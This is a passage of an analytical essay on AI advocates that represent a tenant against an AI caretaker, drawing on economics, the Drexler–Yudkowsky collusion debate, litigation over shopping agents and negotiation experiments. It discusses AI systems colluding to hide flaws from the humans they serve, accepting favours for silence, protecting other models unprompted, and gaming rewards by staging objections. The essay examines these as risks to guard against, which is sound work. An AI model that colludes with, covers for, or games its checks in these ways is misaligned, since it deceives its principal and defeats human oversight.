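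An advocate's values can replace some or all of the reward it needs. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, shows that a decision-maker can hire partisan experts more cheaply than impartial ones. In Ruth's case, an impartial advocate needs a reward of more than 20 to report the flaw. An advocate that already values telling her the truth at 15 needs a little more than 5, and one that values it at 25 needs no reward.

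The paper extends a line of research that began with *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which explains why it can help to have a separate advocate for each side. Suppose the default decision is to postpone Ruth's move, and an investigator earns a fee only if the evidence changes that decision. If the investigator finds one good reason to move her at once and another to cancel the move, reporting both would leave the default in place and earn nothing, so the investigator hides one. Two advocates paid for opposite outcomes would each report the evidence that helps their side.

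Human partisans usually have their convictions before anyone hires them, but a developer has to train an AI advocate's convictions into it and can't yet do that reliably. Even if the training succeeds, an advocate that puts a fixed value on honesty will stay silent if the caretaker offers it enough. If the same flaw affects 1,000 tenants, the caretaker might lose 40,000 units by correcting it, which raises the value the advocate must put on honesty to refuse a deal to 20,000. An advocate that values honesty towards Ruth at 25 would report every small mistake but accept a deal to hide the largest one, so tests with small stakes would not reveal the problem.

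It would be safer if the advocate treated honesty towards its client as a rule that it never trades for anything else. No favour could then persuade it to break that rule, but favours could still influence conduct that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an advocate with a rule against hiding known flaws could still accept a favour for not searching for flaws.

An AI advocate might side with the caretaker even if the caretaker offered it nothing in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes acted to protect other models without being told to.

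### Whether capable AI systems would collude

People who can't trust one AI system might have others check it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends this idea against the common objection that superintelligent systems would collude. Drexler describes a collection of question-answering systems in which some propose plans and others look for faults in them. A single honest critic could expose a deception, so all the critics would have to go along with it, and the designers can make that difficult.

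The table lists the conditions that Drexler considers important and applies them to Ruth. Drexler added the communication condition after the 2019 list, and it appears in the restatement *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Ruth's advocate and one caretaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Two |
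| One system refuses | The others can carry on | The deception fails | It fails, if anyone acts on the advocate's report |
| Histories and goals | They are similar | They are diverse or opposed | Depends on how developers trained the two |
| Communication | It is free | It runs through a few limited channels | Fairly free, because they have to negotiate |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little | They meet for years |
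| Knowledge of the situation | They all share it | Each knows only its own task | They share most of it |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the conditions that make collusion harder anyway. Designers who want better answers will use several different systems, give them competing roles and give each one only the information it needs for its task. They can also use a fixed copy of a model for each question, so that it keeps no memory of earlier questions and can't develop ways to collude with the other systems over time.

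Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, disputed this in an online discussion in 2022. His argument starts from the premise that very capable systems have something to gain by cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites. Suppose two systems each want all of a resource worth 100, and people will switch both off if either reveals what they are planning. Each can expect 50 on average if they keep quiet, take the resource and toss a coin for it, but both get 0 if either talks. Only a system that hated the other's success as much as it valued its own would be indifferent between keeping quiet and talking, because winning would be worth 100 to it and losing −100, for an average of 0.

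Two systems that would both gain by cooperating may still not do so if each fears that the other will betray it. Yudkowsky's next premise is that they can predict each other's reasoning well enough to overcome this fear. Each cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return, and they may never need to exchange a message.

The last premise is that people can't join such a bargain. They can't model a superintelligent system well enough to know whether it would keep its side, so it has no reason to make its behaviour depend on theirs. If people could model one that well, Yudkowsky adds, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of rival systems, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

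Others in the discussion challenged the first premise. One argued that two systems with far-reaching goals will eventually fight over the same resources, so any alliance between them is temporary and either might as well ally with people. Another replied that they could still cooperate until then. The reply seems stronger in a case like Ruth's, because if the advocate and the caretaker cooperate for ten years before they fight, she will have spent those years in the drier town.

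Drexler replies, in part, that describing an arrangement of AI systems that would collude doesn't refute the claim that some arrangements would resist collusion. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would have to show that collusion is inevitable in every arrangement, and Drexler knows of no explicit argument for that. Yudkowsky accepts that some set of 20 superintelligent systems would include one that defects, but doubts that developers could find such a set using current training methods.

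Drexler also questions the second premise. A system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that some systems are unlike it and have the job of exposing it, so it should conclude that deception is risky. He does not think intelligence requires a mind with lasting goals, either. A language model can simulate many characters without having aims of its own, and a system that does one limited task at a time may have nothing to gain from a bargain.

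Yudkowsky concedes that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what they could do to protect people before stronger ones arrive. Drexler answers that relatively weak systems could still be superb at limited jobs, such as engineering design and the testing of plans against simulated attackers, and could help people build strong defences in advance.

Drexler's designers decide what each system knows and remembers, and in the later restatement people use AI advice to choose between the plans. People could set up such checks while they still control the infrastructure, but Ruth's advocate arrives after they have lost that control. It also can't be a memoryless system with one narrow task, because it has to know her well and follow her case for years. She therefore loses several of Drexler's safeguards even if he is right about collusion in general.

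*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) takes a more moderate view. AI systems will have better tools for cooperation, so they will probably cooperate more with each other than with people, though how much more is unclear. They might check and balance each other while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. The paper draws a comparison with the US constitution, which works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise considers it possible for many AI systems to reach a fairly stable mixture of competition and cooperation. Ruth would benefit only if the systems competed partly over how well they treated people like her.

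### One advocate or many

In a comment on the Open Agency Architecture, a later proposal for making advanced AI safe, one writer finds Drexler convincing that collusion can be made very unlikely, but only with careful design and large groups of systems. For an unconstrained contest between two AIs, such as a debate in front of a human judge, the writer agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion probably becomes nearly certain as the systems become more capable.

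An advocate and a single caretaker are only two parties, so on this view Ruth should not rely on them to oppose each other. Reproducing Drexler's conditions would take a large group of advocates. If each advocate independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to collude, the chance that all of fifty advocates collude is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a single advocate.

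Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether those choices would be independent. Fifty copies of one model facing the same offer will probably all accept it or all refuse it, which brings the figure back to about 95 per cent. Drexler accepts that a designer must often treat copies as a single source of information. If Yudkowsky is right, even different systems could coordinate their choices by predicting one another. Training the advocates separately would then help against weak systems but not against the strongest.

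A group of advocates is also harder to silence than a single one. If the flaw that affects 1,000 tenants were exposed, the caretaker would lose 40,000 units. Each advocate that values honesty at 25 will keep quiet only in return for a favour that uses about 50 of the caretaker's units. If any one of them could expose the flaw, the caretaker has to do a favour for every advocate that has noticed it. Favours for 500 advocates would use 25,000 units, which is less than the caretaker would lose from exposure, but favours for 1,000 would use 50,000, which is more. The caretaker therefore gains from the deal as long as fewer than 800 advocates know about the flaw. Advocates from related lineages are easier to silence as a group, because many of them will miss the flaw and need no favour.

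Adding advocates helps only under some rules for handling their objections. One participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough allies for a coup. How hard the deception is depends on how many systems must take part in it. If the caretaker reopens a plan only when most of 51 advocates object, it has to win over just 26 of them, but it has to win over all 51 if one well-supported objection is enough to reopen the plan.

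Another safeguard, suggested alongside the middle view, is to give AI systems jobs where a bad contribution can slow down the work but can't make the result wrong. For example, an advocate could point to a line in Ruth's forecast, and ordinary software could recalculate it. Neither the advocate nor the caretaker could then pass off a false sum as correct, but they could still agree to leave the line that matters unchecked.

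### Building opposition into the advocate

A developer might try to remove the gains from cooperation by giving the advocate goals opposed to the caretaker's. In Tirole's model, an advocate with exactly opposite goals would lose 40 whenever its silence gained the caretaker 40. Since the advocate receives only a fraction k of the value of any favour, the caretaker could never compensate it. Yudkowsky agrees that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but thinks building them would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives.

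Another participant replied that reversing a goal is easy, since a designer can change "maximise" to "minimise". That is true of a formula in a training program, but the trained model may not adopt the reversed formula as its own goal. An advocate that had only learned to sound hostile to the caretaker might still accept a favour from it.

Even if the reversal worked, it would be terrible for Ruth. Her caretaker values years of life, so an advocate with exactly the opposite values would favor her dying sooner. It would oppose the move because the drier air is good for her lungs, and it would oppose heating her home.

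A more sensible goal is for the advocate to care about what Ruth gains or loses by her own standards. That removes the perverse objections, but it doesn't rule out deals. With k at 0.5, the advocate resists only if Ruth's stake is more than half of the caretaker's. If Ruth would lose 15 units from the move and the caretaker would lose 40 from reporting the flaw, the threshold is still 20, so an advocate that cares about her loss exactly as much as she does would take the favour.

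A developer could instead train the advocate to object to everything, which would at least prevent it from quietly giving up. Suppose the caretaker makes 100 decisions about Ruth in a year, 90 good and 10 bad. Each objection leads to a review, which causes her 2 units of harm through delay if the decision was good and prevents 20 units of harm if it was bad. An advocate that always objects prevents 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm and causes 90 × 2 = 180, for a net benefit of 20. One that objects to 8 of the bad decisions and 9 of the good ones prevents 160 and causes 18, for a net benefit of 142.

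The caretaker also learns nothing from an advocate that always objects. Such an advocate's objections are right 10 per cent of the time, the same share as if the caretaker had picked decisions to review at random, so even a well-meaning caretaker would have no reason to review them. The selective advocate's objections are right in 8 cases out of 17, or about 47 per cent of the time.

Rewarding the advocate for each successful objection would push it to choose its objections well, but would also give the caretaker an easy way to win its favour. Suppose each success brings the advocate 5 units. The caretaker can plant trivial mistakes, let the advocate object successfully, and lose only 1 unit correcting each one. The advocate then gains 5 units for every unit the caretaker gives up, so k is 5 instead of 0.5, and the threshold for hiding a mistake worth 40 to the caretaker rises from 20 to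 200. To Ruth, the advocate's record would look excellent. This would be harder to do if the reward depended on how much each correction mattered to her, as judged by someone other than the advocate or the caretaker.

Yudkowsky raises a different worry, that AI systems watching one another for deception have to be good at thinking about deception and other minds. Ruth's advocate needs some of this skill to notice when the caretaker misleads it, but the same skill would help it arrange a deal and hide it from her.

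An advocate also has to be able to accept an offer. Ruth has admitted that she would move if her closest friend came too. If the caretaker offers them neighbouring flats in the drier town, an advocate that opposes everything will turn down an offer she would have accepted. A good advocate might withdraw its objection, but so would a corrupt one, and Ruth would need to know which had happened. Tirole's owner is safe as long as no reward is hidden. Similarly, Ruth's advocate should show her everything the caretaker has offered, including anything it has offered the advocate, and let her decide.

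## Who appoints, pays for and can remove the advocate

An advocate that shows Ruth every offer the caretaker makes could lose its post for doing so. Whether it keeps the post depends on who holds five separate powers: choosing the advocate, supplying the computing power it runs on, updating it, deciding which records it can read and which proceedings it can join, and removing it. Requiring only that humans appoint the advocate does not settle who holds the other four powers.

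### Five powers over one advocate

Suppose the tenants in Ruth's building elect a council, which chooses an advocate from a developer with no ties to the caretaker. The caretaker holds the other four powers. Ruth's forecast runs to 4,000 pages and contains one mistaken assumption, which the advocate has a 90 per cent chance of recognising if it reads the right page. The caretaker rations computing time because hospitals need it too, so the advocate can read only 400 pages. If it can't tell which pages matter, its chance of finding the mistake is 9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if it could read them all. A routine update meant to discourage frivolous objections then makes it half as likely to recognise the mistake, which reduces its chance of finding it to 4.5 per cent.

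The caretaker also withholds the records of earlier forecasts, so the advocate can't show that the same assumption has failed before. The hearing is in the week after the move. If the advocate still manages to overcome these obstacles, the caretaker can suspend it while checking for a malfunction. The council can then appoint a replacement, which will work under the same conditions.

The caretaker's power to remove an advocate can influence the advocate even if the caretaker never uses it. An advocate that cares only about its clients still has a reason to avoid suspension, because it can't help any of them while it is switched off. If it has 200 clients, it might drop Ruth's case so that it can keep helping the other 199.

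What happens after an appointment can matter more than who is chosen. The president nominates American federal judges, yet they often rule against the government, partly because the constitution lets them keep their posts during good behaviour and forbids Congress to cut their pay. An AI advocate lacks one protection that judges have, because updates can change how it reasons after it is appointed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that platform companies could use alignment techniques, the training methods meant to make AI systems behave well, to restrict what users do. They also expect platforms to buy up small developers that threaten them, so the council's unaffiliated developer might not stay unaffiliated.

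Someone also has to keep paying for the advocate. Say it costs $20 a month to run, or $240 a year. A public body that renews this funding annually can threaten to withdraw it. A $6,000 endowment earning 4 per cent a year would produce the same $240 without anyone's approval. But if the caretaker owns the data centres and quadruples its prices, that income covers only three months of each year. Owning the hardware is therefore safer than having the money to rent it, though the hardware still needs electricity, and an advocate able to follow the caretaker's reasoning may need more hardware than fits in a flat.

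### A present dispute over access

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a real person. The dispute was over whether users could let the assistant into their Amazon accounts when Amazon objected.

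In March 2026, a federal district court in California found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever users had agreed to, and ordered Perplexity's AI shopping assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and threw it out on 4 August.

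The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court treated the assistant as a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the user. This depended on how Comet works. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges left open whether they would decide differently about a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

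Under this ruling, an advocate running in a private cloud might therefore have a weaker legal claim to access a website than one running on its user's own hardware, even if the user controls both equally.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's view that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against harm from AI agents and should set the terms on which agents enter their sites. The court refused the request on 10 September.

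The ruling covered only anti-hacking law and a temporary order, so the case went back to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions users had accepted as customers.

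Amazon, which has blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse, says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon may have a fair point about identification, since a website can't hold an agent responsible if it can't tell the agent from its user. But Amazon also has a commercial stake. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider industry fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

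Hacking law may thus allow a user's agent to access a service that still blocks it. Amazon's customers can at least take their agents to another shop, and a court that Amazon obeys will hear the contract claim. But Ruth has only one housing office, and her caretaker writes its conditions of use.

### Choosing an advocate you can't judge

Letting Ruth choose her own advocate protects her from one that somebody else picked for their own purposes, and she can replace it if it stops listening to her. But she may not be able to tell whether her advocate is a good one. Economists use the term "credence goods", from Darby and Karni's 1973 paper *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, for services whose quality is hard to judge even after using them. A patient who recovers after an operation, for example, may never know whether it was necessary.

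Suppose a good advocate wins 30 per cent of cases like Ruth's and a poor one wins 20 per cent, and Ruth initially thinks hers is equally likely to be either. If it loses, the probability that it is good falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or about 47 per cent. If it wins, the probability rises to 60 per cent. She learns very little from either result, and she faces the move only once. Her impressions of its manner won't help much, because people may not notice that a weaker system represents them, and some of Claude's users liked conversations that risked replacing their judgement.

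Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, shows that a market for such services can work well under certain conditions. It helps if the expert is liable for inadequate treatment, and if the customer can verify which treatment the expert supplied. Liability requires a court whose rulings are obeyed, which Ruth may not have. Verification might still be possible, because ordinary software could check a log of which pages the advocate read and which calculations it repeated. That would show if the advocate billed her for 4,000 pages and read only 400, but not whether it understood what it read.

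People who choose an advocate together can choose better by pooling their experience. If two advocates have each handled 100 separate cases, and their true success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, comparing their total successes will identify the better one about 94 per cent of the time. A council can also hire auditors and set tests, which no single tenant could afford.

But a council answers to a majority. If 240 of 300 tenants are happy to move, they will prefer an advocate that negotiates for good flats in the drier town to one that is good at stopping moves, and Ruth is among the other 60. The caretaker would also have only a small group to persuade, possibly with test results that it supplies itself. As a compromise, the council could list competent candidates and let each tenant choose one. Ruth could then rely on the council to judge competence, which she can't, and decide for herself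 things like whether the advocate has understood what she wants.

Drawing lots among candidate systems protects against influence over the people who choose. It also prevents the caretaker from cultivating the chosen advocate before the draw, because it can't tell which candidate will be picked. People could check the draw themselves by rolling dice, even if they understood little of the forecast. But the caretaker could still influence the result by adding candidates to the list. If 2 of 10 candidates would give in to the caretaker, the chance of drawing one of them is 20 per cent. If the caretaker can enter another 10 that would give in, the chance rises to 60 per cent. A lottery also selects an average candidate rather than the best one. Testing the candidates first would raise the average, but a distilled copy of the caretaker might do very well on the tests.

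If several powerful AI systems run different parts of society, such as housing, health, energy, transport and the courts, they could appoint the advocate together. Unlike Ruth, they could judge the candidates' work. The housing system could not install its own choice alone, and the health system might support an advocate that exposes bad housing forecasts, because it has to treat the people those forecasts harm. This arrangement fails if the systems trade votes, or if people would cost all of them less to look after when nobody objects. It also gives less protection than the number of systems suggests if they make the same mistakes.

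### How many votes it should take to dismiss an advocate

The same systems, or five human bodies, could share the power of removal. Call a body captured if it votes as the caretaker wants, and suppose that each of the five is captured with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If dismissal needs four votes, captured bodies can dismiss a good advocate only if at least four of them are captured. The probability of that is

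5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031,

or about 3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if a single body decides.

The high threshold also makes it hard to get rid of a bad advocate, because the caretaker's allies will vote to keep it. At least four bodies must be free of capture, which has a probability of

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.528,

or about 53 per cent. A single body would be free to dismiss it 70 per cent of the time. Changing the number of votes trades one danger for the other:

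| Votes needed to dismiss | Captured bodies can dismiss a good advocate | Uncaptured bodies can dismiss a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 17% |

These figures assume that uncaptured bodies can recognise a bad advocate and agree to act, so the right-hand column is optimistic.

The default when nobody acts matters as much as the number of votes required. Suppose the advocate's term ends every year and renewal, not dismissal, needs four votes. Two captured bodies can then block renewal by withholding their votes, and the chance that at least two are captured is 47 per cent. The caretaker can therefore remove the advocate much more easily than if dismissal needed four votes, even though the threshold is the same.

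If capture is fully correlated, so that the caretaker controls either all five bodies or none, the chance of losing a good advocate returns to 30 per cent under every rule in the table. Partial correlation also raises the risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared weakness, such as software that all five use, lets the caretaker capture them together. Otherwise it captures each one independently with probability 0.22, which keeps the overall rate for each body at 0.3. The chance that it captures four or more is then about 11 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness. Removing that weakness would protect Ruth far more than adding a sixth body.

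The vote also protects only one of the five powers. If one body supplies all the advocate's computing power, the caretaker can silence the advocate by capturing that body alone, and the overall danger is back at almost 31 per cent. It would be better for each body to supply enough that any two could keep the advocate running. The caretaker would then have to capture at least four bodies to shut the advocate down, and the chance of that would be 3 per cent, the same as the chance of a wrongful dismissal.

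### The cost of serving several masters

Bodies that can dismiss an advocate may start to act as its principals. Economists use the term "common agent", after Bernheim and Whinston's 1986 paper *Common Agency*, for an agent that several principals try to influence at once. The paper proves that principals who set their rewards separately get the most efficient action only if, acting together, they could get it without paying more than they would if they could observe the agent's effort. That condition usually fails when effort is hidden, results depend partly on luck and the agent dislikes risk. The principals as a group then do worse than they would under one agreed contract.

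If the five bodies reward the advocate separately, useful work may not get done. Suppose a thorough search of housing forecasts takes 10 units of the advocate's computing time, and the result would be worth 3 units to each body. Together they would gain 15 units, so they should reward the advocate for the search. But each gains only 3 and would benefit just as much if the others provided the reward, so each may wait and the search may never happen. Separate rewards can also cancel out. If the courts offer the advocate 4 units for pursuing a case and the energy system offers 4 for dropping it, both use up influence without changing the advocate's incentives.

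The five bodies also don't include Ruth, and an advocate that has to keep four of them content will learn which of her wishes they find tiresome. The bodies can limit this if they agree in advance on one set of duties that the advocate owes her, offer it no rewards of their own, and dismiss it only for breaching those duties. They then protect the advocate's role, and Ruth remains its only principal. They must also publish their reasons for a dismissal, because otherwise a body could punish the advocate for annoying it and call that a breach.

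### Which system holds the office after an update

Developers can copy, split and retrain AI systems, so an advocate may not be the single, lasting thing that the discussion so far has assumed. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the resulting confusion with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the user's network has been using a defence contractor's network. No AI system admits to having authorised this, and some of those involved no longer exist.

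The paper separates thin identification, which connects each action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals that rewards and penalties can influence. To do both, it proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp can own property, make contracts and go to court. An action counts as the A-corp's only with its secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other systems.

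Ruth's advocate could hold its role through an A-corp that Ruth owns, which would own the hardware, the records and the right to speak for her. If the caretaker ran a thousand copies of the advocate until one accepted the move, that acceptance would not count because the copy would have no certificate. The role would continue if the model were replaced, much as a company continues when its director is replaced.

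The certificate proves who has authority, but it doesn't prove that the holder still resembles the system Ruth chose. A caretaker that can update the advocate can change the system that holds the certificate without forging anything. *How to Count AIs* predicts that incentives and selection will keep an A-corp's goals stable. Its managers will share control only with systems that have the same goals, since any other system might take the resources, and A-corps that delegate badly will lose their money and computing power and disappear. This selection works poorly for an advocate funded by an allowance. If the caretaker supplies the allowance, a corrupted advocate won't run out of computing power, and may well get more of it than an honest one.

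The certificate could instead lapse whenever the model's weights change, until the new version has passed a test. The result would then depend on which earlier version the test uses for comparison. Suppose that each update makes the advocate 1 per cent less likely to object to a bad decision, and that the test allows a fall of up to 2 per cent from the previous version. Every update would pass, but after 50 of them the advocate would object to only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, of the bad decisions it would once have challenged. Comparing each version with the one that Ruth originally approved would have revealed the decline after three updates.

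An advocate should change in some ways as it learns more about the person it represents. It could keep what it learns in a separate file and leave the model unchanged, so that auditors can test the model on other people's cases. Gwern's guardian angel could not easily work this way, because it stores what it knows about the person in weights that change with every correction.

Even if the certificate works perfectly, a caretaker that supplies the advocate's computing power may be able to copy the advocate and practise on the copies. Suppose that any one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the advocate to concede. If the caretaker tries 5,000 unrelated arguments on copies, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then present only that argument to the real advocate. Running the advocate on hardware the caretaker can't read would prevent this, which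 is another reason to consider who controls the computing power as well as who pays for it.

### Whoever distributes the advocates

The most serious objection to AI representatives came from a commenter on Greenblatt's post about them. The commenter argued that giving everyone a loyal representative requires a central system that trains the models faithfully and pays to run them for people who can no longer earn money. Such a system would threaten everyone who already has power, so they would try to take it over before anything else. A government could do this without abolishing the system, by making the reasonable-sounding demand that every representative be loyal to the law first and then rewriting the law.

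The commenter also thinks there is no good time to begin. While AI systems are weaker than skilled people, a company's lawyers will use them far better than a tired worker with no expertise will. By the time the systems are so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, the worker will already have lost her leverage.

Another commenter replied that "everyone in power" is not a single group. Politicians and companies need one another's support to change the law, and while some would try to corrupt the system, others would defend it for their own reasons. In a small current example, Meta has a commercial reason to get users' agents into Amazon's shop, and Amazon has one to keep them out. Users therefore gain a powerful ally on this point without having to organise, though Meta would not be an ally to a user whose complaint was about Meta.

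Like the low figure in the voting example, this reply depends on the assumption that the caretaker or anyone else would have to capture each body separately. It works well for a society with several rival powers but poorly for Ruth's, where every possible defender depends on the same caretaker.

Having more than one distributor also helps. Greenblatt proposes requiring AI companies to let outsiders fine-tune their models. Many firms could then offer loyal versions, and a hostile government would have to take over or regulate all of them. These firms would still depend on the few companies that own the underlying models. Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to capable models that platforms don't own. That would reduce the dependence, but it would also give the state that funds those models a larger role, which is what worries the first commenter.

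Early advocates could concentrate on a few rules that are hard to reverse, such as those on who holds the hardware and who may update the models. They don't have to win every dispute with a corporate legal team. Ordinary voters have won lasting rights against opponents who had better advice, though at the time they could withhold their votes and labour.

The demand for loyalty to the law is harder to answer, because few people would want an advocate that helps its client commit crimes. Human lawyers have to obey the law, but in many countries the law leaves them free to argue that the government is wrong. A developer could similarly train an advocate to obey laws that limit the methods it uses for Ruth, but not laws that change whom it argues for. A later government could still order a change. But if each advocate ran on its owner's hardware and accepted updates only with the owner's consent,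 Ruth and millions of others could refuse the new version.

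## A weaker advocate facing a stronger AI

Even if Ruth owns her advocate and runs it on hardware that nobody else can switch off, the caretaker may out-argue it. Kulveit raised a similar objection in June 2025, about companies and states rather than a caretaker. If everyone gets an AI representative, companies and governments will have them too and can pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can still outsmart it, because both sides think with human brains. Kulveit doesn't expect that to remain true when "my o5-mini-cheap" faces "corporate o8-maxed-inference", invented names for a budget model and a top model with all the computing time it can use.

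Companies would still have an advantage if they were limited to the same models as everyone else. A company can run many copies of a model that share what they learn and work towards one goal, while people's representatives have different goals and may struggle to act together. In Ruth's building, each of the 300 advocates sees one forecast, while the caretaker sees all of them. A faulty assumption might show up only as a pattern across forty forecasts. To find it, the advocates would have to pool their clients' medical details, and tenants who are happy to move have little reason to agree to that.

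Kulveit imagines that people have 60 per cent of the world's agency (roughly, the capacity to pursue goals and influence events), and that companies and states have 20 per cent each. If representatives double what people can do, while AI makes companies and states ten times as effective, people's share falls to 120 ÷ (120 + 200 + 200), or 23 per cent. Without representatives, it would fall to 60 ÷ 460, or 13 per cent. The multipliers are invented, but the example shows how Kulveit can think that representatives help at the margin and still want a state aligned with its citizens.

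Kulveit is unsure how much a difference in ability changes the outcome of a negotiation. Kulveit's research group began experiments on this but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money. Others have since run similar experiments.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, without consulting anyone.

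Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know about this comparison until they had completed a survey. In the one real market, which used only Opus, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

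In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a person's broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This suggests that Ruth could not make up for a weak advocate by telling it to bargain harder.

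Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

The evidence that people lose money with a weaker agent is stronger than the evidence that they can't tell. If the fairness scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, a weak agent's losses as buyer and as seller would cancel out in the average rating. The 11 people who preferred Haiku's results may simply have liked the things it bought. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

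The market was also friendly, since the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. One asked Claude not to come across as a haggler. Both models came from the same developer, so the experiment can't show what happens when an advocate and its opponent have different training. The gap between Haiku and Opus may also be much smaller than the gap between Ruth's advocate and a caretaker.

### When unequal agents negotiate

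An earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found similar losses. Nine models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more when they replaced the buyer and received 7 to 14 per cent less when they replaced the seller. Some weak buyers told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then asked for that amount, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time.

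These models are old, and newer, more capable ones seldom make such blunders. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over how many goods a buyer would order and what it would pay. The companies' weakest models, which were from an earlier generation, agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for the newer mid-range models and zero for the most capable ones. Such mistakes are easy to catch with a calculator. For example, a seller whose goods cost $30 each to make loses $100 if it agrees to supply 50 of them for $1,400.

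A more capable model did not always get the better deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, with GPT-5.2 still the seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Alibaba's most capable model kept 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' leading models. An advocate's habits can therefore matter as much as its general ability. The split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be. Ruth can't wait for a better offer because the caretaker has already set a date for her move, but this is a lack of bargaining power rather than of skill.

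Conceding easily doesn't reliably secure a deal either. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that in 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the buyer most willing to concede got the smallest share of the gains and completed the fewest purchases.

Current models also have weaknesses that can benefit a less capable opponent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this accurately but did not reliably get better deals from it, and opening offers heavily influenced the final terms. If Ruth's advocate accidentally revealed that she would move with her closest friend, such a model might not take full advantage, but it would be unwise to count on a caretaker having the same weakness.

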